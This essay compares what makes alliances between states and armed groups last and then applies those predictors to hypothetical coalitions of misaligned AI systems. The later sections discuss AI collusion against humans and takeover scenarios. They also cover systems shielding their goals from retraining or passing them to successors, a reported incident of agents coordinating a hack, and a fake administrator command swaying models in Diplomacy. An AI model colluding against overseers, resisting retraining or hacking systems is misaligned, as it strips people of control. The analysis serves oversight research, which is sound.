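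Blair and colleagues count two groups as sharing an ideology if they have the same religion or the same type of aim (leftist, right-wing, nationalist or environmentalist). This test is broad, and about 58 per cent of all entries pass it. They measure repression by the human rights record of the country where the groups are based, or the worse record if there are two countries. This record describes how a government treats people in general, which may differ from how hard it pursues a particular group.

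The table shows the estimated effect of a shared ideology at the average level of repression and at one standard deviation below and above it. The figures are calculated from the coefficients in the study's online appendix. The formation column covers both kinds of alliance, and the others cover only material alliances.

| Repression | Odds of a new alliance, any shared ideology | Hazard of ending, any shared ideology | Hazard of ending, shared religion | Hazard of ending, shared leftism |
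|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 times | +29% | −13% | +34% |
| Average | 4.0 times | −2% | −35% | +11% |
| High | 3.0 times | −26% | −51% | −8% |

The appendix labels its durability coefficients as standardized. However, they agree with its simpler model, which finds almost no average effect of ideology, only if they refer to a one-point change on the original repression scale. The table uses that interpretation.

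Armed groups that share an ideology are clearly more likely to form alliances, but the effect of shared ideology on how long alliances last is much less certain. The estimated effect on duration changes as repression rises, but this change is significant only at the 10 per cent level for ideology in general and for leftism, and is not significant even at that level for religion. In a competing risks model, which treats a move from material to purely rhetorical cooperation as a different event from a complete break, the change is more than twice as large and is significant at the 5 per cent level.

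Religion appears to protect alliances more than leftism does, as the theory would predict if congregations and clerics are better at holding groups to their promises. But the two estimates come from different samples and neither is precise, so they are not enough to establish which effect is larger.

Blair and colleagues do not measure monitoring or trust directly, so the case for the mechanism depends on comparing two types of alliance. If the mechanism is right, ideology should matter more for material alliances, in which partners learn each other's secrets, than for rhetorical ones. They find that ideology has no significant effect on how long rhetorical alliances last, but that model has only 551 observations, and its estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the one for material alliances.

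The results for alliance formation fit the mechanism less well. If ideology solves a problem of trust that repression makes worse, it should also help groups more in forming alliances when repression is high. But for ideology in general, the advantage shrinks under high repression, from about five times the odds of forming an alliance to about three. Among leftist groups, the advantage for material alliances grows from about five times the odds to more than nine.

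The durability result could also have a simpler explanation. Groups with the same ideology want similar things, and may stay together under pressure because they have less to disagree about, even if neither could detect a betrayal. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing pairs of groups with equally similar aims, only some of which recruit from the same community.

### State sponsors as guarantors

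A foreign government that arms both partners might also hold an alliance together. In the 2024 dissertation *The Ties That Bind*, Yang proposes that sponsors make alliances between militant groups last longer in three ways. They pay the costs of cooperation, give the groups a more stable structure for coordinating, and help each group withstand the campaign of the government it is fighting, so that the alliance does not end unintentionally. Yang adds that a shared sponsor may reduce competition between the groups.

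To test these ideas, Yang first examines whether groups with sponsors have more allies and gain more new ones each year, then uses survival models to compare the risk of failure for alliances with and without sponsored members. Yang also contrasts Hamas with al-Qaeda in a case study, concluding that Iran largely facilitated Hamas's relations with other Palestinian groups and helped it avoid some of the difficulties al-Qaeda had in keeping its network together.

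The contrast between Hamas and al-Qaeda illustrates the theory but cannot isolate the effect of sponsorship. Hamas and its Palestinian partners operate in a small area and have a common enemy, whereas al-Qaeda's affiliates are scattered across several continents and fight different governments. Hamas might therefore have found it easier to hold its alliance together even without Iran's sponsorship.

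Blair and colleagues included a shared sponsor as a control variable and found no clear effect on how long material alliances last. Their main estimate is an 11 per cent higher hazard of the alliance ending, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 88 per cent higher. The competing risks model instead gives a 28 per cent lower hazard, which is also not significant. These figures neither confirm nor refute Yang's argument, which also covers groups whose partners have no sponsor or a different one.

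Sponsorship could make alliances last longer without making the partners more loyal, by making each group less likely to be destroyed. If each of two groups has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, their alliance has a 19 per cent chance of ending that way, even if neither would ever leave. A sponsor that halves each group's risk cuts the alliance's risk to just under 10 per cent. Yang's third mechanism works this way, while the second concerns how the partners deal with each other. A finding that sponsored alliances last longer would not show which mechanism was responsible.

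### Leaving the winning side

Groups that fight for control of a country have a further reason to change allies, because they will have to share that control if they win. Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* that such groups look for a minimum winning coalition, an alliance strong enough to win but with as few partners as possible. The weaker partner in a winning alliance may therefore defect and prolong the war for a chance to be relatively stronger in another winning alliance.

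Suppose group A has 35 per cent of the fighting strength in a civil war, B has 40 per cent and C has 25 per cent. C is allied with B, and together they have 65 per cent. If they divide the spoils in proportion to strength, C gets 38 per cent of them (25/65). If C joins A instead, the new alliance has only 60 per cent of the strength, but C's share rises to 42 per cent (25/60).

That alone does not give C a reason to switch. If an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, C can expect 25 per cent of the spoils either way (0.65 × 25/65 or 0.60 × 25/60), because the lower chance of victory offsets the larger share. The same would be true of any alliance C joined.

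C has reason to switch sides if it fears that a stronger partner will take more than a proportional share of the spoils after they win. Suppose partners divide the spoils in proportion to the square of their strength. C can then expect about 18 per cent with B and 20 per cent with A, so it leaves the stronger side. The argument depends on C being unable to make a partner keep its promise about how to divide the spoils. An outsider who could guarantee C's share would remove its reason to defect.

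In May 1997 an Uzbek commander in northern Afghanistan, Abdul Malik Pahlawan, agreed to share power with the Taliban, who then marched into Mazar-i-Sharif. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, he changed his mind two days later, when he realized that his group would have less power than he had hoped. He joined two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out. The case fits the argument well, although it was probably Malik's view of what the Taliban would give him that changed in those two days, rather than the balance of forces.

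Christia studied the wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia in detail and tested the argument on 53 civil wars with several warring parties. She found that the distribution of power between and within groups was the main influence on how alliances formed and changed, and on whether groups split. *Who Joins and Who Fights* (2020) supports part of this, finding that informal coalitions in civil wars are more likely when the potential partners are similar in strength and their combined strength is not too great. That result concerns which coalitions form, so it does not show that a shift in power breaks up existing ones.

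Christia also gives identity a much smaller role than Blair and colleagues give ideology. A roundtable on her book published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, quotes her view that identity is "useful for public consumption" but does not explain leaders' decisions. The two findings may apply to different groups. The warring parties Christia studied could realistically win and had to worry about dividing the country. MGAR also includes many small groups with no prospect of victory, whose main worry may be that an ally will betray them to the police. If so, ideology should protect alliances less as victory becomes more likely. Testing this would require measuring each group's chances of winning over time.

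### Missing evidence and destroyed partners

The durability estimates depend on how well the sources cover each alliance. Suppose alliances really end at a rate of 5 per cent a year, whether or not the partners share an ideology. Suppose also that each year, evidence of a surviving alliance permanently stops appearing in 5 per cent of cases if the groups share an ideology and in 10 per cent if they do not, perhaps because coders more readily assume that like-minded groups are still cooperating. The recorded hazards would then be about 10 and 14.5 per cent, and a shared ideology would appear to reduce the risk by a third. Repeating the analysis with only the entries that have specific evidence would show how far the results depend on inference, but it would also create false endings in years the sources missed.

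In 376 entries, coders could not determine what the relationship involved, and the main analysis counts these as years without an alliance. Such gaps are more common when groups share an ideology and repression is high, so they may make those alliances look shorter than they were, which would bias the results against the study's main finding. Blair and colleagues report that their results hold when they drop the 191 entries in which a coder had still judged the relationship cooperative.

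Kahn found that MGAR lists many aliases and front organizations as separate groups. A group and its front share an ideology and have little reason to part, so counting them as allies would exaggerate how much shared ideology protects alliances. The data also list ten provinces of Islamic State separately from the parent organization. The main results hold without Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, which rules out the most obvious source of this error, but smaller groups listed under several names could still bias the results.

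The destruction of a member is harder to account for in alliances between armed groups than in alliances between states. ATOP codes a state's loss of independence separately, but the competing risks model in *Honor Among Thieves* has no such category. If destroyed groups are counted as having ended their alliances, the hazard combines defeat with desertion. If they drop out of the data, the estimated hazard of desertion is probably too low, because allies would most want to leave a group that is close to defeat.

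The same ambiguity affects research on the killing or capture of leaders. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) found that a group's alliances are more likely to end after it loses its leader, particularly its founder. The paper gives three reasons: the group can no longer function properly, its allies become afraid, and the partners come to disagree about strategy. Only the last two involve a decision about the alliance.

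### The same predictors for states and armed groups

The table compares these results with the main findings for states. The figures for states are changes in the hazard of violation, except the one for threat, which refers to premature termination.

| Condition | Alliances between states | Alliances between armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Power shifts | +154% after a member's power changes | The main influence on changing alliances in Christia's civil wars |
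| Partners of unequal strength | −59% for a major and a minor power | No clear effect |
| Outside threat | +62% when the threat falls, at one cut-off only | −10% for each point of repression, not significant at the 5% level |
| Change at the top | Higher risk when a dictatorship's new leader has different supporters | Higher risk after a group loses its leader |
| Shared values | Alliances between democracies last longer | Shared ideology may protect alliances under heavy repression |

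The clearest difference from alliances between states is in the effect of unequal strength. For material alliances, the estimated effect of moving from equal to extremely unequal partners lies between a 19 per cent reduction in the hazard of ending and a 30 per cent increase, which rules out a reduction close to the one found for states. Morrow's theory may explain this, since a weak state can offer bases in return for protection, while a weak militant group may have little that a strong one wants. But Blair and colleagues measure strength by counting attacks in the Global Terrorism Database and assign zero to any group missing from it. Two missing groups therefore appear equal whatever their real strength, which could hide an effect.

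The small average effect of repression may combine two opposite effects. Each additional point on the repression scale is associated with a 25 per cent higher hazard of the alliance ending if the partners don't share an ideology, and a 13 per cent lower hazard if they do. Walt's cases suggested that a growing threat can either unite allies or persuade them that their cause is lost, and ideology may influence which happens. But the 25 per cent estimate could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the two estimates is the same interaction that was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

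## Which predictors could apply to coalitions of AI systems

Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether several powerful misaligned AI systems, each pursuing goals its developers did not intend, would cooperate if their goals also differed from one another's. Some expect such systems to act together against humans and divide the gains. Others expect their differing goals to prevent cooperation, or think people could arrange for them to do so. The answer depends partly on conditions that researchers have already studied in states and armed groups.

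### Whether AI systems would side together

Colonial powers with long histories of war against each other still cooperated to exploit weaker peoples. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* uses such cases to argue that AI systems would do the same. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The essay attributes this cooperation to communication rather than loyalty. Powerful parties can bargain with each other faster and more often than the weak can bargain with either of them, so they reach terms that suit themselves and leave out the weak.

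The essay also describes closer forms of cooperation that humans could not join. Very advanced systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choice without communicating. They might also build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and give it all their resources.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that two AI systems might inspect each other's workings to check for honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third system that both trusted. It adds that people could not take part in such a deal because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

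Much of this depends on how well one system can understand another. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AI systems may have no explicit goals to merge. It compares reading another system's code to two people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler makes the opposing case that coalitions of AI systems can be fragile. He returns to an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and rejects the claim that capable systems will inevitably collude. He argues that collusion is robust among a few similar systems that communicate freely, observe one another's actions over repeated decisions, and can succeed even if some members defect. It is fragile among many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, especially if they have few channels of communication and any one of them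 can expose the plan. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to prefer the second arrangement, since competing systems and independent critics produce better answers.

The number of members matters a great deal if one informer is enough to expose a coalition. If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing, a coalition of three has an 86 per cent chance of keeping its secret, and a coalition of thirty has a 21 per cent chance.

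The two camps disagree more about the circumstances that advanced systems will be in than about what holds a coalition together. A few superintelligent systems in constant contact would meet most of Drexler's conditions for robust collusion, while thirty specialized systems that rarely communicate would meet hardly any. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists both conflict and collusion among the risks from interacting AI agents. The same systems could plausibly collude for a time and then come into conflict, but none of the report's headings concerns how long a coalition would last.

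### A rule for carrying findings over

We can't infer the size of an effect among AI systems from an estimate made on states. Leeds and Savun's 154 per cent increase in the hazard of violation after a change in power is an average over treaties that governments signed between 1816 and 1989. It reflects how fast states gain and lose power, how much a bad reputation harms them, and how often they reconsider their commitments. The frequency of review alone can greatly change how long a member stays. A government that reviews an alliance once a year, with a 5 per cent chance of leaving each time, will probably stay for more than a decade. A system that reconsidered every hour, with the same chance of leaving each time, would have a 29 per cent chance of staying through the first day.

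A mechanism, by contrast, can work wherever its conditions hold, but those conditions need checking in each case. For example, inequality between members seems to protect alliances between states but had no clear effect among armed groups, perhaps because a weak group has nothing like a military base to offer.

AI systems also differ from states in ways that could change how a mechanism works. They can interact very fast, which makes it easy to renegotiate but also allows one partner to complete a betrayal before the other responds. They may also be able to inspect a partner, so they could rely less on reputation than states do.

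Even an imperfect inspection could make cooperation worthwhile. If cooperating with an honest partner gains 3 units, cooperating with a dishonest one loses 10, and 60 per cent of potential partners are honest, cooperating with an unknown partner loses 2.2 units on average. A check that passes every honest partner and rejects 80 per cent of dishonest ones raises the honest share of those that pass to 88 per cent, and cooperating with one of them then gains about 1.5 units on average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggests copying a partner and running the copy in various situations. But a partner that recognized the test could behave well until it ended, and the result would apply only until somebody retrained the partner.

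Checking a partner this way requires its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which a misaligned Chinese system, Deep-1, can run copies of a misaligned American one, Agent-4, only because hackers have stolen Agent-4's weights. The two systems still combine their operations into one interdependent entity so that neither can defect, rather than relying on what Deep-1 learns from the copies.

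### Copies of one model and systems from different developers

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights, whereas no two governments are identical. *If Anyone Builds It* counts the copies as a single AI as long as they work towards the same end and do not seriously compete. By that definition, such copies are not a coalition. *How to Count AIs* adds that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so it may be unclear how many members a coalition has or whether one has left.

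Copies are also unlikely to make independent decisions. The example of the thirty possible informers assumed that each member decided independently. If thirty copies in the same situation all reach the same decision, the chance that the secret survives is 95 per cent, the same as for a single system. Adding members, which makes a coalition of different systems more fragile, may therefore have no effect on a coalition of copies.

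*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days. The incident is evidence that one developer's agents can coordinate, but not of how long a coalition lasts.

### Alliances between language models in Diplomacy

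The most direct experiments use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player can break a promise without warning (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a system trained for the game. More recent experiments use general-purpose language models that were not trained specifically for Diplomacy.

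Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model they tested play France in 20 games of the board game Diplomacy. Devstral-Small, a small model, played all six opponents. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and the games ended by the game year 1925 at the latest. After each round, every player rated each of the others on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (2).

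The six opponents had identical weights, but each played for its own country against the rest. Copies of one model can therefore become rivals if their instructions give them different goals. The view that copies would take the same side could still be right, because it concerns goals acquired in training.

Other players' ratings of a player usually fell as its military grew. This fits the idea that shifts in power strain alliances, but a player grows largely by taking territory from others, who may be reacting to the attack rather than to the attacker's strength. The ratings are also only labels the models chose, and a model may call another an ally while planning to attack it.

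OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when its military was large. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back, because it was reluctant to take territory from allies. They compared it with Kimi-K2, the other top performer, on a score that rewards survival, territory and early victory. Without negotiation o3 led by a statistically significant 3.1 points, and with negotiation by 0.65, which was not significant. This is weak evidence that alliances restrained o3, because judging by the reported p-values, two leads would differ by this much nearly 40 per cent of the time even if negotiation made no difference.

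*SPIN-Bench* (2025) also compared games with and without negotiation. Negotiation sharply reduced the scores of o1 and o1-preview, two earlier OpenAI models, but did not significantly reduce DeepSeek-R1's. An analysis of 1,864 messages found that models often kept to simple patterns of communication when a partner betrayed them or a new alliance formed. If a model barely adapts to a betrayal, its alliance may last for that reason, which would make duration a poor measure of loyalty.

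These models are now old. On the research organization Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, o3 scores 147 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161. A stronger model might notice a betrayal that o1 missed, or be better at hiding one.

The rules of Diplomacy limit this evidence, and using better models would not change that. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that the game is zero-sum, although players need coalitions to succeed. For a player trying to win outright, an ally's gain must eventually come at that player's expense. AI systems that could share a large gain would have more reason to stay together. The games also end on a known date, so they cannot show how long an open-ended coalition would survive.

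### The predictors compared

The table gives a verdict on whether each mechanism found or proposed for states would operate in a coalition of AI systems. "Likely" means that the mechanism's conditions would probably hold, not that the coalition would probably end.

| Predictor | Copies of one model | Systems from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in relative capability | Unlikely | Likely |
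| Receding threat | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Better partner elsewhere | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Retraining or replacement | Likely | Likely |
| Unequal partners | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Issue linkage | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Fixed terms | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Democracy | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Separate offers from an enemy | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Most predictors get the same verdict for copies of one AI system because their mechanisms require partners with different goals. Copies that want the same outcome have little to bargain over, even if one has more computing power. The reasons below therefore concern systems from different developers unless they mention copies.

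### Capability, threat and other partners

When members divide the gains according to their strength, a later change in strength gives one of them a reason to reopen the agreement. For example, if two systems fought over a prize worth 100 units, the first might expect to win 60 units and the second 40, but each would lose 10 units by fighting. Both would therefore prefer a 60:40 split to a fight. If their strengths were then reversed, the second system could expect 50 units from a fight after losses, which is more than its agreed share of 40.

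The relative capability of AI systems has been changing quickly. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times from then through June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Those 17 changes overstate how often one developer overtook another, because Epoch AI also counts changes between models from the same developer. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed one another at the top. Epoch AI also counts leads of any size. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by about half a point, while the confidence interval around each score is at least nine points wide. The index summarizes performance on tests, which is only part of what would make a system a strong partner. The system's access to computing power or to its developer's security systems might matter more.

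Even with fewer real changes, the relative strength of a coalition's members would probably shift over a year. If they could bargain quickly, they could respond to many of these shifts by agreeing to new terms instead of breaking up. In the example, any split that gives the second system between 50 and 70 units leaves both better off than fighting. But each might hesitate to accept terms that another shift could overturn within weeks.

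A jointly built successor would solve that problem by fixing the division permanently, but the members would have to stay together until it was ready. In AI Futures Project's scenario, manufacturing enough chips to enforce such a deal takes nearly a year, and the deal could collapse at any time before then. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the top place would change hands about seven times in a year. The capability mechanism is therefore likely to apply, at least until the members have given up control to a successor that none of them can change.

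A receding threat is a harder predictor to assess. The threat here is humans, who can shut a system down or retrain it. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, misaligned systems would search hardest for ways to collude when people were about to succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, since that would end their chance of taking power. A growing threat would then hold the coalition together. Once humans could no longer interfere, the systems would have only each other to fear and a great deal to divide, like the members of an offensive alliance after a victory.

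The AI systems might have settled the division by then. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* admits that any of them might try to sabotage the joint successor in favour of its own goals if they cannot reliably predict one another's choices. It expects them to solve this problem because humans sometimes keep international treaties. The evidence from states is too weak to show whether they would. If the coalition broke up after its victory, it would be too late to restore human control.

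A better partner could offer a system more computing power, useful access or safer terms. *The polarity problem* suggests that people might keep some influence as members of a coalition that includes AI systems, as small states gain influence through multilateral coalitions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues, in effect, that superhuman systems would see little to gain from a treaty with humans. The two views may describe different periods. Today people control the electricity, chips and legal permissions that AI systems need, but they would become less attractive partners if they lost that control.

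In the scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner later make a deal with Elara-3, an aligned American system, and all three divide outer space among themselves. The two misaligned systems keep their original partnership and abandon some of the human governments that had hosted them. Among states, too, a new outside alliance was associated more with revising the old treaty than with breaking it. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot confirm that pattern for AI systems. A system might also be unable to leave a partnership if it had merged its operations with its partner's, or if its developer had cut it off from other systems. It is therefore uncertain whether this predictor applies to coalitions of AI systems.

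### Retraining and replacement

Alliances with dictatorships were at greater risk when a new leader depended on different groups in society. The AI counterpart is a change in a system's goals, either because its developer retrains it or because a new model replaces it. Replacing a model with one that has the same goals is more like a change of prime minister within the same party.

This mechanism probably applies more strongly to AI systems than to states. Developers replace models often, and the new model has no legislature or court of its own to hold it to its predecessor's promises. If a coalition has four systems from different developers, and each replacement independently has an even chance of changing a system's goals, the chance that all four still have their original goals after one replacement each is only about 6 per cent.

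An even chance may be too high. Developers reuse data and methods, so training that went wrong once may go wrong in a similar way again and give the new model much the same unintended goals. A misaligned system might also try to pass on its goals, as Agent-4 does in the scenario by steering its company's research. Agent-4 can also protect its goals from further training. Even a successor with different goals might keep an agreement that still suited it, as Russia's government did with Soviet treaties in 1991.

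New instructions can change how an AI system behaves without retraining, whereas a state would need a new government to change its priorities as much. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions for Mistral-Small to encourage attack, and the share of its orders that told a unit to stay where it was fell from 59 to 24 per cent. Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the original instructions and nine of ten with the most aggressive ones. The experiment measured aggression, not loyalty, but an early version of the new instructions told models to support their own attacks before their allies' moves.

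Retraining is also the clearest way to divide copies. If a developer retrained half the copies of a model and left the rest running unchanged, the two groups might no longer share a goal. The unchanged copies would also have to work out which of the others they could still trust, and they could not do this from identical names or past conduct.

### Unequal partners, treaty terms and democracy

AI systems could make an exchange like Morrow's bargain of protection for autonomy. In the scenario, Agent-4, the more capable partner, supplies ideas for better algorithms, while Deep-1 supplies computing power and a secure position inside a Chinese company. But unlike a state that provides protection, a system that has handed over an algorithm cannot take it back. Within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4. Inequality would protect a coalition only if the stronger member kept supplying something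 the weaker one could not copy, so it is uncertain whether this predictor applies.

Issue linkage should help hold a coalition of AI systems together if a system that broke one promise would also lose the benefits of others. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* relies on this in its story of two colonial powers, neither of which wants to cheat the other over one territory while they are negotiating over trade. Systems that hid each other's mistakes, shared computing power and exchanged research would likewise have more to lose from a quarrel. But the selection problem in the treaty data applies here too, since systems that already trusted one another would be the most willing to cooperate on many matters.

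Fixed terms are unlikely to affect coalitions of AI systems the way they affect military alliances. An expiry date gives governments an occasion to revise a treaty, but systems that can bargain in seconds do not need one. A scheduled retirement might even weaken a coalition, since a system that expects its developer to switch it off soon has little to lose by betraying a partner beforehand, unless it cares what happens to its successor.

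Of these predictors, democracy has the weakest counterpart in AI systems. An AI system has no voters or legislature, and taking a vote among its copies would not create an electorate with interests of its own. One argument that democracies are reliable allies is that they are open to outsiders, and this might also apply to AI systems if partners could inspect their decisions. But if inspection made coalitions last longer, that would be an effect of transparency rather than democracy.

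### Separate offers

People trying to break up a coalition of AI systems could reward one member for informing on the rest, much as a state at war offers one of its enemies a separate peace. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this plan to children governing a city of sociopaths and paying informers from a chest of treasure. The plan would fail as soon as the sociopaths could seize the chest.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* gives a different reason to expect failure. In its story, a tribe offers to help one colonial power trick the other. The two powers meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and the targeted power learns of the plan. It then makes its rival a better offer than the tribe could.

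The colonial powers can pay from wealth they already have, but AI systems planning a takeover can promise only shares of an uncertain prize. Suppose two systems have a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 units, which they would split equally. The misaligned systems in AI Futures Project's scenario estimate their chance of success at 10 per cent at one point. Staying in the coalition is then worth 5 units to each system. If one promised the other its whole share, staying would still be worth only 10 units to the other, so a reliable human offer of 11 would beat any counter-offer. If the chance of success rose to 50 per cent, people might have to offer more than 50 units. Offers to individual systems should therefore work best early, while a takeover still looks unlikely. This matches the finding that states are more likely to abandon a wartime coalition when its prospects are poor.

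Copies would be harder to divide in this way, because an offer that persuaded one would probably persuade them all. Persuading them all would be even better than a split for people trying to stop a takeover.

Language models can change their allegiances quickly, at least in a game. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and instructed the model playing Turkey to win them over in a single phase of negotiation. They tested six methods in 20 trials each. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message faking an administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods and produced more than twice as large a shift. The targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, and the study measured how they classified Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it. Still, a model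 that abandons its position because of a fake command is not responding to a better offer, and an AI partner could use the same trick to win it back.

A more capable system would also consider whether people would keep the bargain. Once it had informed on its partners, its developer could retrain or delete it, and it could not sue. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and misaligned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, including the right to make contracts. A contract would make a separate offer more believable, but only if the system expected courts to keep enforcing it after people no longer needed the informer's help.
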